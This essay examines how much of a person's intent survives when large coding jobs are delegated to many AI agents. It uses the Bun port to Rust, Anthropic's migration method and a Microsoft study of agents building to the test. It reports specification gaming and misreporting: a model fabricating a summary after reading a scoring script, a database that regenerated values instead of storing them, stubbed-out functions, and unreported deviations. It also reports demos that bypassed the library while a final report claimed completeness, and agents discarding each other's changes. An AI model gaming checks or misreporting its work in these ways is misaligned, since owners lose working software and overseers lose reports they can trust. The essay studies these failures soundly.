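# How much human intent survives when work is delegated to many AI agents at once

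## What is handed over, and where intent can be lost

In delegated software development, a person describes the program they want and judges the result mostly by automatic checks. Software divides the job among many AI agents that work at the same time, and only code that passes the checks is added to the program. The jobs have become very large. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving a JavaScript toolkit of more than half a million lines to a different programming language in 11 days, using 64 agents at once.

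At that scale, the person who ordered the work cannot read it line by line before it ships, so instructions and tests have to convey their intent. Intent here means everything they want from the work, including what they never wrote down. Intent fidelity is the degree to which the finished program does what the person wanted, and it can be low even when the program passes every check.

### From request to merged code

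An agent is an AI model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, puts it. The tools might include a file editor and a command line, and the loop ends when the model judges the task done. The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, opens the files, runs the commands and feeds the results back. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* summarizes this division as "agent = model + harness". On a large job, the harness also hands out the tasks and runs the checks.

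The person starts with a specification, or spec, which describes what to build. It may be a page of prose, a formal document or, if the job is a port, an existing program. A port is a rewrite in another language or framework that should keep the old program's behaviour. Because the agents work separately, the person usually adds a rulebook of general rules that every agent must follow, such as how to translate each pattern of the old language into the new one.

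*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a script that checks which output files already exist and divides the remaining work into batches. Each agent writes the code for one batch and leaves a to-do comment wherever it cannot translate with confidence. Separate AI instances then review the code under instructions to find what is wrong with it. Next, the code goes through a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Each compiler error becomes a new task in the queue.

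Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so the harness next runs the test suite, a set of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Programmers call whatever determines whether an output is correct an oracle, which can be a test suite or an older program that people trust. Anthropic's guide recommends checking, before relying on the oracle, that the original program passes and a deliberately broken copy fails. Once the tests pass, the agents summarize their work, and the person receives the code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone with authority over the project can merge or send back.

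The person's intent enters this chain when they write the instructions and when they look at the result. They may also step in along the way, as they do on big projects. Between those points, the agents work from the written record and from what their training taught them about what people usually mean.

### One small request

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which looks simple but can be read in more than one way. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4.

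A shop manager might put that line into the spec for a new billing program, where the integers are customer numbers. If a number occurs twice, two people have been filed under it by mistake, and the manager wants to hold both accounts back until somebody has sorted them out. The manager therefore wants 1, 3, 4, but Lahiri notes that typical model-written code returns 1, 2, 3, 4. What the manager *wanted but did not write* is lost before any agent has started work.

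Models fill in some of what people leave out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements anyway, but not reliably. A new version of a model could do more than 20% worse on a requirement that its predecessor had handled well. Experienced engineers also leave requirements unstated. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked for a database with an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable version took up 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. Nobody had written that the program should leave some memory free. When they added a line saying so, the same agent left about 15% free.

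Suppose the shop manager notices the ambiguity and rewrites the line to read "drop every number that occurs more than once, and keep the rest in their original order." The tests contain only lists in ascending order, so a program that sorts its output passes all of them. The rule about order was *written but not tested*. Such failures are not rare. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming issues, in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

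If the tests also included an unsorted list, an agent told to make them pass could still write code that recognises the handful of lists in the test suite and returns a stored answer for each. The requirement would then be *tested but met in an unwanted way*, because every test would pass but the program would be useless on any other list.

Researchers call this specification gaming, or often reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues had by then collected about 60 cases, including a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it and a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*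 (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test that suits coding agents better, under which an action counts if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. All the models tested did this in most of eight settings. In one setting, the agent had to summarise a set of articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in that format.

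Two more weak points in the chain concern what the person is told about the work. Say the agent finds that its method is too slow for long lists, so it cuts the lists off at 10,000 entries. Its summary reads "duplicate removal implemented, all tests pass" and doesn't mention the cutoff. This is a silent deviation, in which the code departs from the spec and the agent doesn't report it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) give a real example in *Building to the Test*. They asked agents for a reusable library of table components. In one run, the closing report listed components with sorting, selection and resizing, but the delivered code was a single 1,758-line file with no library in it.

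Alternatively, the agent may mention the cut-off in the fortieth line of one summary among several hundred, and the manager approves the pull request without reading that far. The departure was *reported but not read*. Lahiri thinks this is becoming normal, because agents produce code faster than people can review it and many developers now accept it with little or no review. Sumner relied on the test suite and AI reviewers to become confident enough to merge a pull request that added more than a million lines.

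Agents can also add things. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a business rule, such as quietly discarding duplicate refund requests, that no one asked for and no document contains. An invented rule departs from intent as much as a forgotten one does, and is probably harder to find, because a reviewer who checks the spec line by line will find every line satisfied.

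### Three sets of programs

A little set notation makes it easier to see which repair helps with which loss. Take all the programs that the agents might hand in. Let A be the set that the person would accept if they understood fully what each program did. Let S be the set that satisfies the spec, and T the set that passes the tests. Intent fidelity is then the chance that a program which passes is one the person would accept:

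fidelity = P(A | T)

The chance runs over the programs that this particular group of agents, with this harness, would actually produce.

Lahiri uses two terms for the fit between a spec and the intent behind it. A spec is sound if it rejects nothing correct, so that A lies inside S. It is complete if it rejects everything incorrect, so that S lies inside A. Expert reviewers can misjudge this fit. Lahiri describes a formal spec that reviewers had labelled "strong", for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The spec required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. It was sound, but it was badly incomplete because an empty list always satisfies it.

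Here is a worked case with invented numbers. The agents produce 1,000 programs, of which 400 pass the tests. The 600 failures cost money but do not affect fidelity. The 400 that pass divide like this:

| | Person would accept | Person would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the spec | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Violates the spec | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Fidelity is 280 out of 400, or 70%. Improving the tests until they catch every violation of the spec would remove the 40 programs in the second row and raise fidelity to 270 out of 360, or 75%, the most that testing against this spec can achieve. It would also remove ten programs that the person would have been happy with, because the spec was stricter than its author. Suppose the person instead keeps the old tests and adds one forgotten requirement to the spec, with a test for it. If this removes 60 of the 90 unwanted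 programs in the first row, fidelity rises to 280 out of 340, about 82%. Which repair raises fidelity more depends on how many unwanted programs are in each row, and a test report doesn't show that.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured something close to P(A | T). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. Roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's automatic grader would not have been merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate for today's models. The study also shows that A is not sharply defined, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches METR included that the projects had already merged. The estimate of one half already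 corrects for this.

### The database that stopped storing data

The best-known recent case of a program inside T and far outside A comes from Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, including the computer scientist Ion Stoica. They built a system in which agents write a complete key-value store, the simplest kind of database, where a client stores a value under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it. The agents revised the code repeatedly, and each version was checked for correctness and measured for speed.

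After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput on a standard benchmark jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator where the program was supposed to look up values. The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. The recomputed values matched the originals byte for byte, so the correctness checks passed. But the program never stored the values, so a user would have lost any data that couldn't be recomputed this way.

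Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that database, built a general account around it. A developer or agent keeps revising an implementation P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R stands for the written requirements, which approximate what the stakeholders intend. The difference between the two is the *requirement gap*. M is a model (not a language model) of the environment in which the program will run, including the workload, the hardware and the ways parts can fail. The difference between M and the real environment is the *model gap*. They argue that in the database case the requirement gap was that no one had written that the store must keep whatever values clients supply, and the model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable while real ones are not.

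That division is debatable, because the sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print already include a rule that a read must return the last value written. A store that regenerates its values breaks that rule as soon as a client writes a value it can't predict. On this reading, most of the fault lay in the test data, and random values would have exposed the trick without any change to the requirements. Krentsel and colleagues' collection of cases has a clearer example of a gap in the requirements. An optimiser improved its score for spreading work evenly across the parts of an AI model by sending some parts no work at all. The test conditions were realistic, but the written objective lacked a rule that every part must be given work.

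They also name an *evaluation gap*, which opens when E accepts a program that violates R even under the conditions in M, as happened with the shop's sorted test lists. A mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements can close this gap, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, but a proof doesn't close the other two gaps. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where researchers compared an OpenAI proof about fluid motion with the version written for the proof-checking language Lean. The checker correctly verified the statement it was given, but in one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result.

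Sometimes only the person's intent determines whether a shortcut is a flaw or a sound design choice. On another workload, Liu and colleagues' agent dropped the hash function, the step that turns a key into a storage location, and used the key itself as the location. This was fast, but it worked only because the keys in that recording were closely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, the store would have silently returned wrong answers. If the owner's keys really are closely packed whole numbers, though, the same code is good engineering, and Liu and colleagues recommend writing that fact into the spec.

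The three sets alone do not determine a project's fidelity. The database agents were searching for speed, and search changes which passing program the person receives. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 98 of every 100 passing programs are acceptable and the other two use a shortcut that makes them the fastest. If a passing program is picked at random, fidelity is 98%. If the agents independently produce 50 passing programs and keep the fastest, the result is acceptable only if none of the 50 uses the shortcut. The chance of that is 0.98 to the power of 50, so fidelity falls to about 36% with the same spec and tests. Krakovna and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that a better algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

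### Four views and what divides them

Anthropic and Sumner hold that a good rulebook and strict checks preserve intent, and that bad code should be answered by repairing the process that produced it. Ma and colleagues hold that agents deliver what someone checks, which can differ from what someone requested even when the check is accurate. Lahiri places the main loss earlier, between what a person means and what gets written in the spec, because only that person can judge whether the two match. Andrew Kelley, who created the language that Sumner's project moved away from, takes a fourth position, that people must still read the work. According to Techzine, he doubts that a test suite gives enough assurance when earlier bugs had slipped past the same tests.

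A reader could accept parts of all four. They differ mainly on questions of fact, such as whether a program that passes every check does what its owner wanted, whether agents disclose it when they depart from the spec, whether more intent is lost as the number of agents grows, and whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that it can, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete documents as the agent that wrote the code are likely to miss the same things.

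## The view that a good rulebook and strict checks carry intent through

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, and Anthropic's migration team think human judgment belongs in the rules the agents follow and the checks their work must pass. If bad code turns up anyway, Anthropic advises that "you don't fix the code. You fix the process", which covers the rulebook, the prompts and the order of the steps.

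The argument for correcting the rulebook instead of individual files is that the same mistake recurs. Suppose the rulebook allows two translations of a pattern, one of them wrong, and the pattern occurs in 300 files. An engineer who corrects one file has fixed only that file, and other agents are producing more wrong ones in the meantime. Adding a sentence to the rulebook settles the question for every later file, and the agents can redo the ones they got wrong. Anthropic recommends changing the rulebook whenever reviewers keep finding the same mistake. The person watches for these repeated mistakes and leaves one-off failures to the agents.

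Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and he did much of the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells. But the code is public, so outsiders can check some of their account. For *Lessons learned*, the GitHub user michaellady (2026) recovered the rulebook and several internal audits that the team had deleted just before the merge, and compared them with the merged code. michaellady used five AI research agents in this work and had to withdraw an early claim after rechecking it, so the counts are probably more reliable than the interpretations.

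### What Sumner wanted from the port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, bundles code, installs packages and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to release memory. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and leaks and crashes kept occurring where the two systems met. According to a planning document that michaellady recovered, 108 of the last 150 merged changes to Bun involved memory safety, and 75 of those dealt with mistakes that a compiler like Rust's would have rejected.

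Sumner considered a strict style guide for the Zig code, but someone would have had to enforce it in review. "Compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide," he writes. So the choice of Rust already relied on strict checks to carry intent through. Bun's programmers had been trying to release each piece of memory exactly once by paying close attention, and Rust's compiler would check most of that for them.

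In other respects, Sumner wanted Bun to keep the same architecture, features and speed, with code his team could still maintain. He decided to translate everything at once and to make the Rust look like a mechanical copy of the Zig. The planning document describes a slower route, in which old and new code would share one program and each new piece would have to pass the tests, a comparison with the old code and a speed check. Sumner had ported code by hand before and found that gradual rewrites leave temporary code that someone has to remove later.

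### What went into PORTING.md

Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conversation as PORTING.md. The file had 576 lines when Sumner committed it on May 4, according to Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026), and michaellady counted 756 in the final version. Anthropic says eight agents reviewed the rules, each looking for one kind of common failure that Sumner had chosen by intuition.

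Much of the file is a lookup table from Zig expressions to Rust ones. Other rules record decisions that an agent could not have worked out from the file it was translating. For example, Bun contains two versions of a hash function, a routine that turns data into a short number for quick lookup. It keeps the older version because files already on users' disks depend on it. A translator might well merge the two, which would make those files invalid, so the rule for the package manager is "Do NOT swap to Wyhash". After the swap, the code would still compile and would pass a test that creates its own files from scratch.

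Another rule begins "Data is bytes, not str." Rust's ordinary text types accept only valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding, while Linux allows file names that aren't. Rust has separate types for file names, but PORTING.md bans those too and has the agents use plain bytes, as the Zig code did. If an agent had turned file names into ordinary text, the new Bun would have failed to open some files that the old one could.

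A third rule bans the popular Rust libraries for networking and background tasks because "Bun owns its event loop and syscalls." The event loop is the part of Bun that decides what runs next, and Sumner's team wanted to keep control of it for speed. The agents also had to keep the "same field order, same control flow" as the Zig code, so that reviewers could compare the two files side by side. Sumner accepted less natural Rust for the time being because the translation was easier to check and his team already knew the original code.

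The rule behind the agents' to-do comments is "Don't guess. Flagging is better than wrong code." Flagging is better because people can search for a marked gap but not for a plausible wrong guess, which looks like the code around it.

Memory needed a separate document because Rust's compiler must be able to determine which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long that memory stays valid, called its lifetime. Zig code mostly leaves this unwritten, and an agent translating one file often can't work it out, because the code that releases the memory may be in another file. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure in Bun, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime, which two more agents then challenged. The answers went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, with 2,253 rows by michaellady's count. The translating agents had to look up their file in the table and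 "trust it over local guessing". After another round of review on both documents together, Sumner read over the result himself.

The reviewers did not catch every conflict in the rules, and some may have appeared as the file grew. In the final text that michaellady published, one row forbids a compact kind of pointer because a version twice the size adds almost no overhead. A few rows down, another requires the compact form "always", because other code depends on its exact layout. Two agents could therefore have made opposite choices while both following the rulebook.

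### From three files to 1,448

Before starting on all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner tried the rules on three. By Anthropic's account, one agent translated the files by the rulebook, another translated three files "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. If a capable agent translating freely produces something different from the rule-based version, there is a fair chance that a rule is bad or missing. The trial revealed two problems that would otherwise have spread through the codebase. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their only purpose is to improve the rules.

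The full run went wrong after about two minutes. All the agents were working in the same folder, and one of them ran a command that sets aside every unsaved change in it, including other agents' changes. Another agent brought a set of changes back, and then an agent ran a command that permanently discards them. The rules hadn't covered how to share a folder. Sumner had Claude add an instruction banning every version-control command except the one that saves a specific file. He also banned the compiler because it was slow. A separate copy of Bun for each agent would have filled the disk, so he settled on four copies with 16 agents in each, or about 64 at once.

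At its peak, this arrangement produced about 1,300 lines of Rust a minute. Two AI reviewers read every line before it went in. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes, and he had planned for that. The agents' instructions for this phase were to capture the Zig code's logic faithfully and leave compiling for later.

### "Get it to compile"

The old Bun compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the new code into about 100 smaller units, which Rust calls crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow two crates to depend on each other, but many parts of Bun's code did. One group of agents worked out and recorded where each piece of code belonged, and another group moved it. The move exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

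The harness ran the compiler on a crate, saved the errors to a file, grouped them by source file and shared them out. After each round of fixes, two agents reviewed the changes and one applied their corrections. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this phase took about 12 hours, from midnight to 11:30 a.m., and that Sumner's team was asleep for part of it.

The agents were told to get all the crates to compile, and Claude took this to mean that it could "stub out the functions with compilation errors". A stub is a placeholder with the right name and inputs but no real content. For example, if an agent replaces the body of a function that reads a settings file with one line that stops the program, the function compiles, but Bun can no longer read settings files. The agents had done what the instruction literally asked. Claude also began to write suspiciously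 long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable.

Sumner gave the reviewers one more rule instead of looking for the stubs. They were to reject any code that needed "a paragraph-long comment to justify why the workaround is OK", on the principle that "the code is wrong — fix the code." He reports that both habits had stopped a few hours later.

The rule is clever because a reviewer can apply it by looking at the length of the comment, without knowing what the correct code would be. It would not catch an agent that took the same shortcut and left no comment. The final PORTING.md goes further: it bans stubs outright and requires agents to port the real body of each function. Together the measures seem to have worked, since michaellady found only one live placeholder of this kind in the merged code. But the ban covered only functions, and a placeholder number got through and caused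 one of the 19 regressions that Sumner's team found and fixed after the merge.

### The test suite and the merge

The first program that compiled crashed as soon as it started. Agents worked on Bun's commands one at a time until each ran, then worked through the tests in batches of about 100 files. For every failing test, one agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections.

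Some of Bun's tests deliberately push a machine to its limits, for example by starting about 10,000 processes. Sumner says that requests alone were not enough to isolate these tests, so he had the operating system cap each run's memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

When the whole test suite first ran on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner himself checked that the tests were really running, tried several commands on his own machine and merged the code. He writes that he was then ready to commit to the rewrite, but not yet to release it.

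| The Bun port up to the merge | |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Lines added by the merge | just over 1 million |
| Time | 11 days |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 6,778 |
| Tests on Debian Linux | 60,624, in 4,174 files |
| Assertions (single comparisons) in those tests | 1,386,826 |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | about $165,000 |

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and he says the team would never have spent that much time.

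The table in his post also has the line "0 tests skipped or deleted", which doesn't rule out edited tests. michaellady lists several changes to tests in the last 48 hours before the merge and suspects that the team was fitting the tests to the new program. One of these changes looks reasonable when checked against Sumner's own account. The test fed Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the whole file without an error and failed the test. Even in a project that relied so heavily on tests, someone had to judge that the program was fine and the number in the test was out of date, because the test suite couldn't show which was wrong.

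### What Sumner read, and what lasted

Sumner went through the rules and the lifetimes table. For most of the 11 days he also read the agents' output, looked for problems, and had Claude change the instructions when he found any. For the final review, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust and holding the code to the two guides. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, with the two versions side by side, though not all of the million lines. michaellady notes that no other person formally approved the merge.

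The clearest case of fixing the process came late and began with a fault in the rulebook. A Rust function can take exclusive access to an object, promising that nothing else will change the object in the meantime. The compiler can then load a value once and keep reusing it. PORTING.md required methods that JavaScript programs call to take exclusive access. But many of these methods call back into JavaScript, which can change the same object.

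Agents searched the port for places where this might do harm and found 277 candidates. After two reviewers rejected the weak ones, the agents inspected the machine code for the rest. In 23 places the compiled program kept using an outdated value. One was a loop that was supposed to wait until a condition became true, but it checked the condition only once, before the first iteration, and could never stop after that.

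The team patched these places one by one. It also changed the program that generates the connecting code between JavaScript and Rust, so that these methods now get shared access by default. That fixed the cause in all the code the generator produces, including future code, which is what Sumner and Anthropic mean by fixing the process. The change could not fix functions that the generator doesn't touch. michaellady found one of the 23 still unpatched in the merged code, in a function that reads encrypted network traffic, although its three sibling functions had all been patched.

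Rules with no check behind them fared worse. Each translated file was supposed to end with a short note rating the agent's confidence as high, medium or low, where low meant that the "logic is probably wrong". michaellady found the note in only one of the 1,448 Rust files and traced this to the harness, which prompted for the note but never checked for it. The team may have removed the notes once they were no longer needed. But the merged code still had 3,376 of the agents' to-do comments, so any clean-up was far from thorough, and some of the doubts the agents had flagged were still open when Sumner merged. By contrast, the merged code has 148 checks on the exact size and layout of data, which PORTING.md also required, and a program that fails one of them does not compile. Judging by this project, agents follow a rule as long as something enforces it, so even a long rulebook depends on the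 checks behind it.

### Krieger's three runs

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, had an internal tool written in Python. Each release took about 30 minutes to build for all platforms. Over a weekend, hundreds of agents turned the tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript, which cut the build time per platform from eight minutes to about two seconds.

Krieger also wanted a new structure, so his rulebook was a design document, and he could not test it by comparing two translations of the same file, as Sumner had. According to Anthropic, he had AI reviewers look for flaws in the design and then ran the whole migration. He reviewed the output, revised the rules and the workflow, threw the code away and ran the migration again. He kept the output of the third run.

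This takes the principle further than the Bun port did. Sumner's agents patched the translated code thousands of times to get it through the compiler and the tests, whereas Krieger treated two complete programs as tests of his instructions. He did not have to foresee everything, because he could see from a finished draft what the rules had left out. This approach is practical only if drafts are cheap to produce. The main part of Krieger's port used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill customers, while the Bun port's agents wrote 690 million and read billions more. Krieger reduced the cost further by having a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, do most of the translation.

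Krieger had no test suite that would work on both versions. Claude wrote a script that ran seven real-life scenarios on the old program and the new one and compared the results, and Krieger counted every change in behaviour as a bug. Agents worked on the failures until all seven scenarios matched. Then Claude designed a larger set of tests, ran it overnight and fixed what broke, four nights in a row. Anthropic says this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted. Unlike Sumner's account of Bun, Anthropic's gives no count of errors found later, so it is harder to tell how well the result matched what Krieger wanted.

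### The method in general form

Anthropic's engineers moved ten code packages to new languages in about a month, and the company turned that work into a six-step method. Before the first step, the team prepares an oracle, which the guide calls the judge, to check the new program. Tests in the old language often call internal functions that won't exist in the new program, so the team should rewrite them to test only the program's external behavior and have agents confirm that the new tests are as strict as the old ones.

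1. Write the rulebook, map which files depend on which, and list the gaps, meaning whatever the new language requires and the old code never stated. For Bun the gaps were memory lifetimes. For Krieger's tool they were descriptions of what kind of data each function accepts, which TypeScript demands and Python doesn't.
2. Test the rules on a small sample or a disposable full run, and throw the output away.
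3. Translate everything, with reviewers for each piece. When a mistake recurs, change the rule and redo the files it affected.
4. Work through the compiler's errors.
5. Run the program and work through the crashes, grouped by cause.
6. Compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's until they match.

The person's time goes mostly into the first two steps, and Anthropic says the last three need less and less human judgment. For those three, it advises leaving single failures alone and reading the error lists for signs of a common cause. A crash in forty tests may come from one bad rule, and in that case the rule needs fixing.

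### What made these jobs favourable

Both ports started from a program that already did what its owner wanted, apart from the faults that prompted the port. If an agent wasn't sure what Bun should do with an odd input, it could check the original Zig code. It couldn't have resolved as many questions from a written spec of the same size. Anthropic lists the existing code as one reason migrations suit agents so well.

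Bun's second advantage was partly luck. Its tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Willison calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. Gergely, who met Sumner shortly before the account came out, thinks others can repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". The million assertions in Bun's tests gave the port about as clear a reward function as a large software project can have.

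A new product has no old program to consult. Anthropic tells teams without tests, "If you can't inherit a referee, have Claude build one", and explains in its guide that this works because the original code remains the ground truth. When Claude writes tests for a new product, it has to take the right answers from the spec, so the tests will miss whatever the spec leaves out. Anthropic offers its method for migrations and doesn't claim that it covers new products.

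Sumner did have one new goal for the Bun port, which was to have fewer memory errors than the old program. Copying the Zig code faithfully would not have achieved that, but Rust's compiler could check much of it. The exception was the roughly 4% of the code in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer vouches for memory safety instead. So the approach can carry through a goal that no earlier program met, provided that someone can find or build a mechanical check for it.

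Many wishes for a new product have no such check. The shop manager with the billing program may want the screens to make sense to a clerk on their first day. A rulebook can help with that, and so can Krieger's habit of building the whole thing, looking at it and starting over. The manager would have to try each draft and turn whatever they disliked into a rule for the next one, and any problem they didn't notice would stay in the program.

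## The view that agents deliver what is checked, not what was asked

The agents on the Bun port seem to have ignored a rule that no check covered. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft think coding agents in general may be prone to this. They argue that once a check decides when the work is done, "what it does not score becomes optional".

On this view, an agent can leave out the main thing a person asked for even when every test is correct and the instructions are clear. This is a stronger claim than the long-standing complaint that tests contain mistakes. If it is true, Anthropic's advice to look for recurring faults and repair the process behind them is harder to apply. An agent that builds to the test produces no failing tests or compiler errors, so a person who watches the error lists would not see the omission.

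### A data table for other programmers

Ma and colleagues told agents to take a data table written for React, a popular framework for building web pages, and rebuild it for Angular, a rival framework. The table comes from Fluent UI, a set of interface components that Microsoft publishes and uses in Teams and Office 365. It has about 5,800 lines of code and lets people select and sort rows and resize columns. The agents had to build the Angular version as a library, meaning code that other programmers can include in their own applications. The task file asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos", so a single web page with a working table would not have met the request.

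The React code served as the spec, which left little to misunderstand. If the original table did something odd, the copy had to do it too.

The oracle was a suite of 222 tests that operate a table in a browser. One clicks a column heading and checks that the sort arrow moves there. Another checks that a selected row is still selected after scrolling away and back. The tests need something to click, so they run on a demo, a set of sample pages that normally use the library as a customer's application would. The agents could run the tests but not read them, and saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The original React table passed all 222 tests, and a faithful copy would too.

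Each agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each worked three times under each of three versions of the instructions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first version, the agent had no access to the tests and had to check its own work. The second offered the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third dropped that warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to stop once the tests passed "and you've covered what the task requires".

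### High scores without a working library

The last column of this table shows how many of four main parts (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) were missing from the library or written a second time in the demo.

| Tests during the work | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts missing or bypassed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
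| Available, with warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Available, with warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Available, looser instructions | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Available, looser instructions | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, all six runs produced real libraries. Ma and colleagues later built a demo around each one to score it, and found that each was missing between 33 and 74 behaviours. The agents had written unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately and don't involve dragging a column or scrolling a page. Only one agent, whose library was missing 33 behaviours, considered a fuller test in a browser, and it decided against this because "the unit tests cover the logic".

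When the tests were available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT run that opened the test tool's help page, never ran the tests and finished in about nine minutes with a usable library that scored 161. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one part of the table worked only because the agent had written it into the demo rather than the library. So even if 221 counts as a pass, only four of the 11 passing programs had a library that did all the work the task assigned to it.

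Column resizing in one of the GPT runs shows how this happens. The agent wrote code in the library to store and change column widths, then wrote a second resizing function inside the demo page. When a test drags the edge of a column, the demo's function changes the width and the library's code never runs. The test correctly passes because the column did get wider. But a programmer who installs the library gets the code that no test has run.

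To find such cases, Ma and colleagues wrote a script that locates the library's code for each part and counts the places where the demo calls the library. A part is sound if the demo calls it, and L2 if the library has working code that the demo never calls. A part is L1 if the library has no such code, or only draws the part on the screen without making it work. The 12 runs with tests available gave 48 verdicts, of which 28 were sound, 12 were L2 and eight were L1.

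They then checked the verdicts by ablation, replacing the relevant library function with one that does nothing and rerunning the tests to see whether they depended on it. One Claude run and one GPT run had passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the library's resizing code broke 12 of those tests in the Claude run and none in the GPT run. No tests broke for any of the 12 parts with an L2 verdict, whereas each of the three sound parts they disabled for comparison failed between seven and 15 tests.

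Some of the agents' notes fit these results. In one run without tests, GPT planned "reusable pieces rather than a demo". In another run, under the looser instructions, GPT decided to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It described the resulting library as complete in its final message, although the library had no working code for selection, sorting or resizing.

Claude also left out smaller things when it had the tests. Without them, it always included the file needed to publish an Angular library, 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests, and strict type checking. In its six runs with the tests, it never included the publishing file or its own unit tests, and it turned on strict type checking only once, even though the library was sound in four of those runs. It left these things out although it worked much longer with the tests. Those six runs took between one and four hours,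 compared with less than half an hour without the tests, and Claude ran the test suite at least 35 times in each.

### How much the experiment can support

The runs with and without tests are a little less comparable than they appear in the table. No agent working without tests delivered a demo that the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote demos for those runs that called the library. Those demos could not bypass the library, so an L2 verdict was impossible. The L1 verdicts are a fairer comparison. All six libraries written without tests could select, sort and resize, while three of the 12 written with tests available, all under the looser instructions, had no working code for resizing.

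The bypassed library code might still work about as well as the libraries that the agents wrote without tests. In that case, the owner would have lost less than Ma and colleagues suggest by calling the code "dead". The ablation does establish that the score carries no information about the quality of that code.

The effect of the wording is hard to judge from three runs per group. Claude went wrong in none of the three runs with the warning and in two of the three without it. But even if the wording made no difference, two failures among six runs would both fall in the group without the warning one time in five. The warning clearly wasn't enough for GPT, because both runs that had the warning and used the tests bypassed the library for three of the four parts.

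Claude's results also count against the strongest version of the view. It averaged 177 without the tests, but in four of its six runs with them, it scored 222 with a library that did the work. An owner would surely prefer those four results, even if they had to add the publishing file themselves. Ma and colleagues studied one task with two models that have since been superseded, and they present the result as proof that the failure exists, leaving open how common it is.

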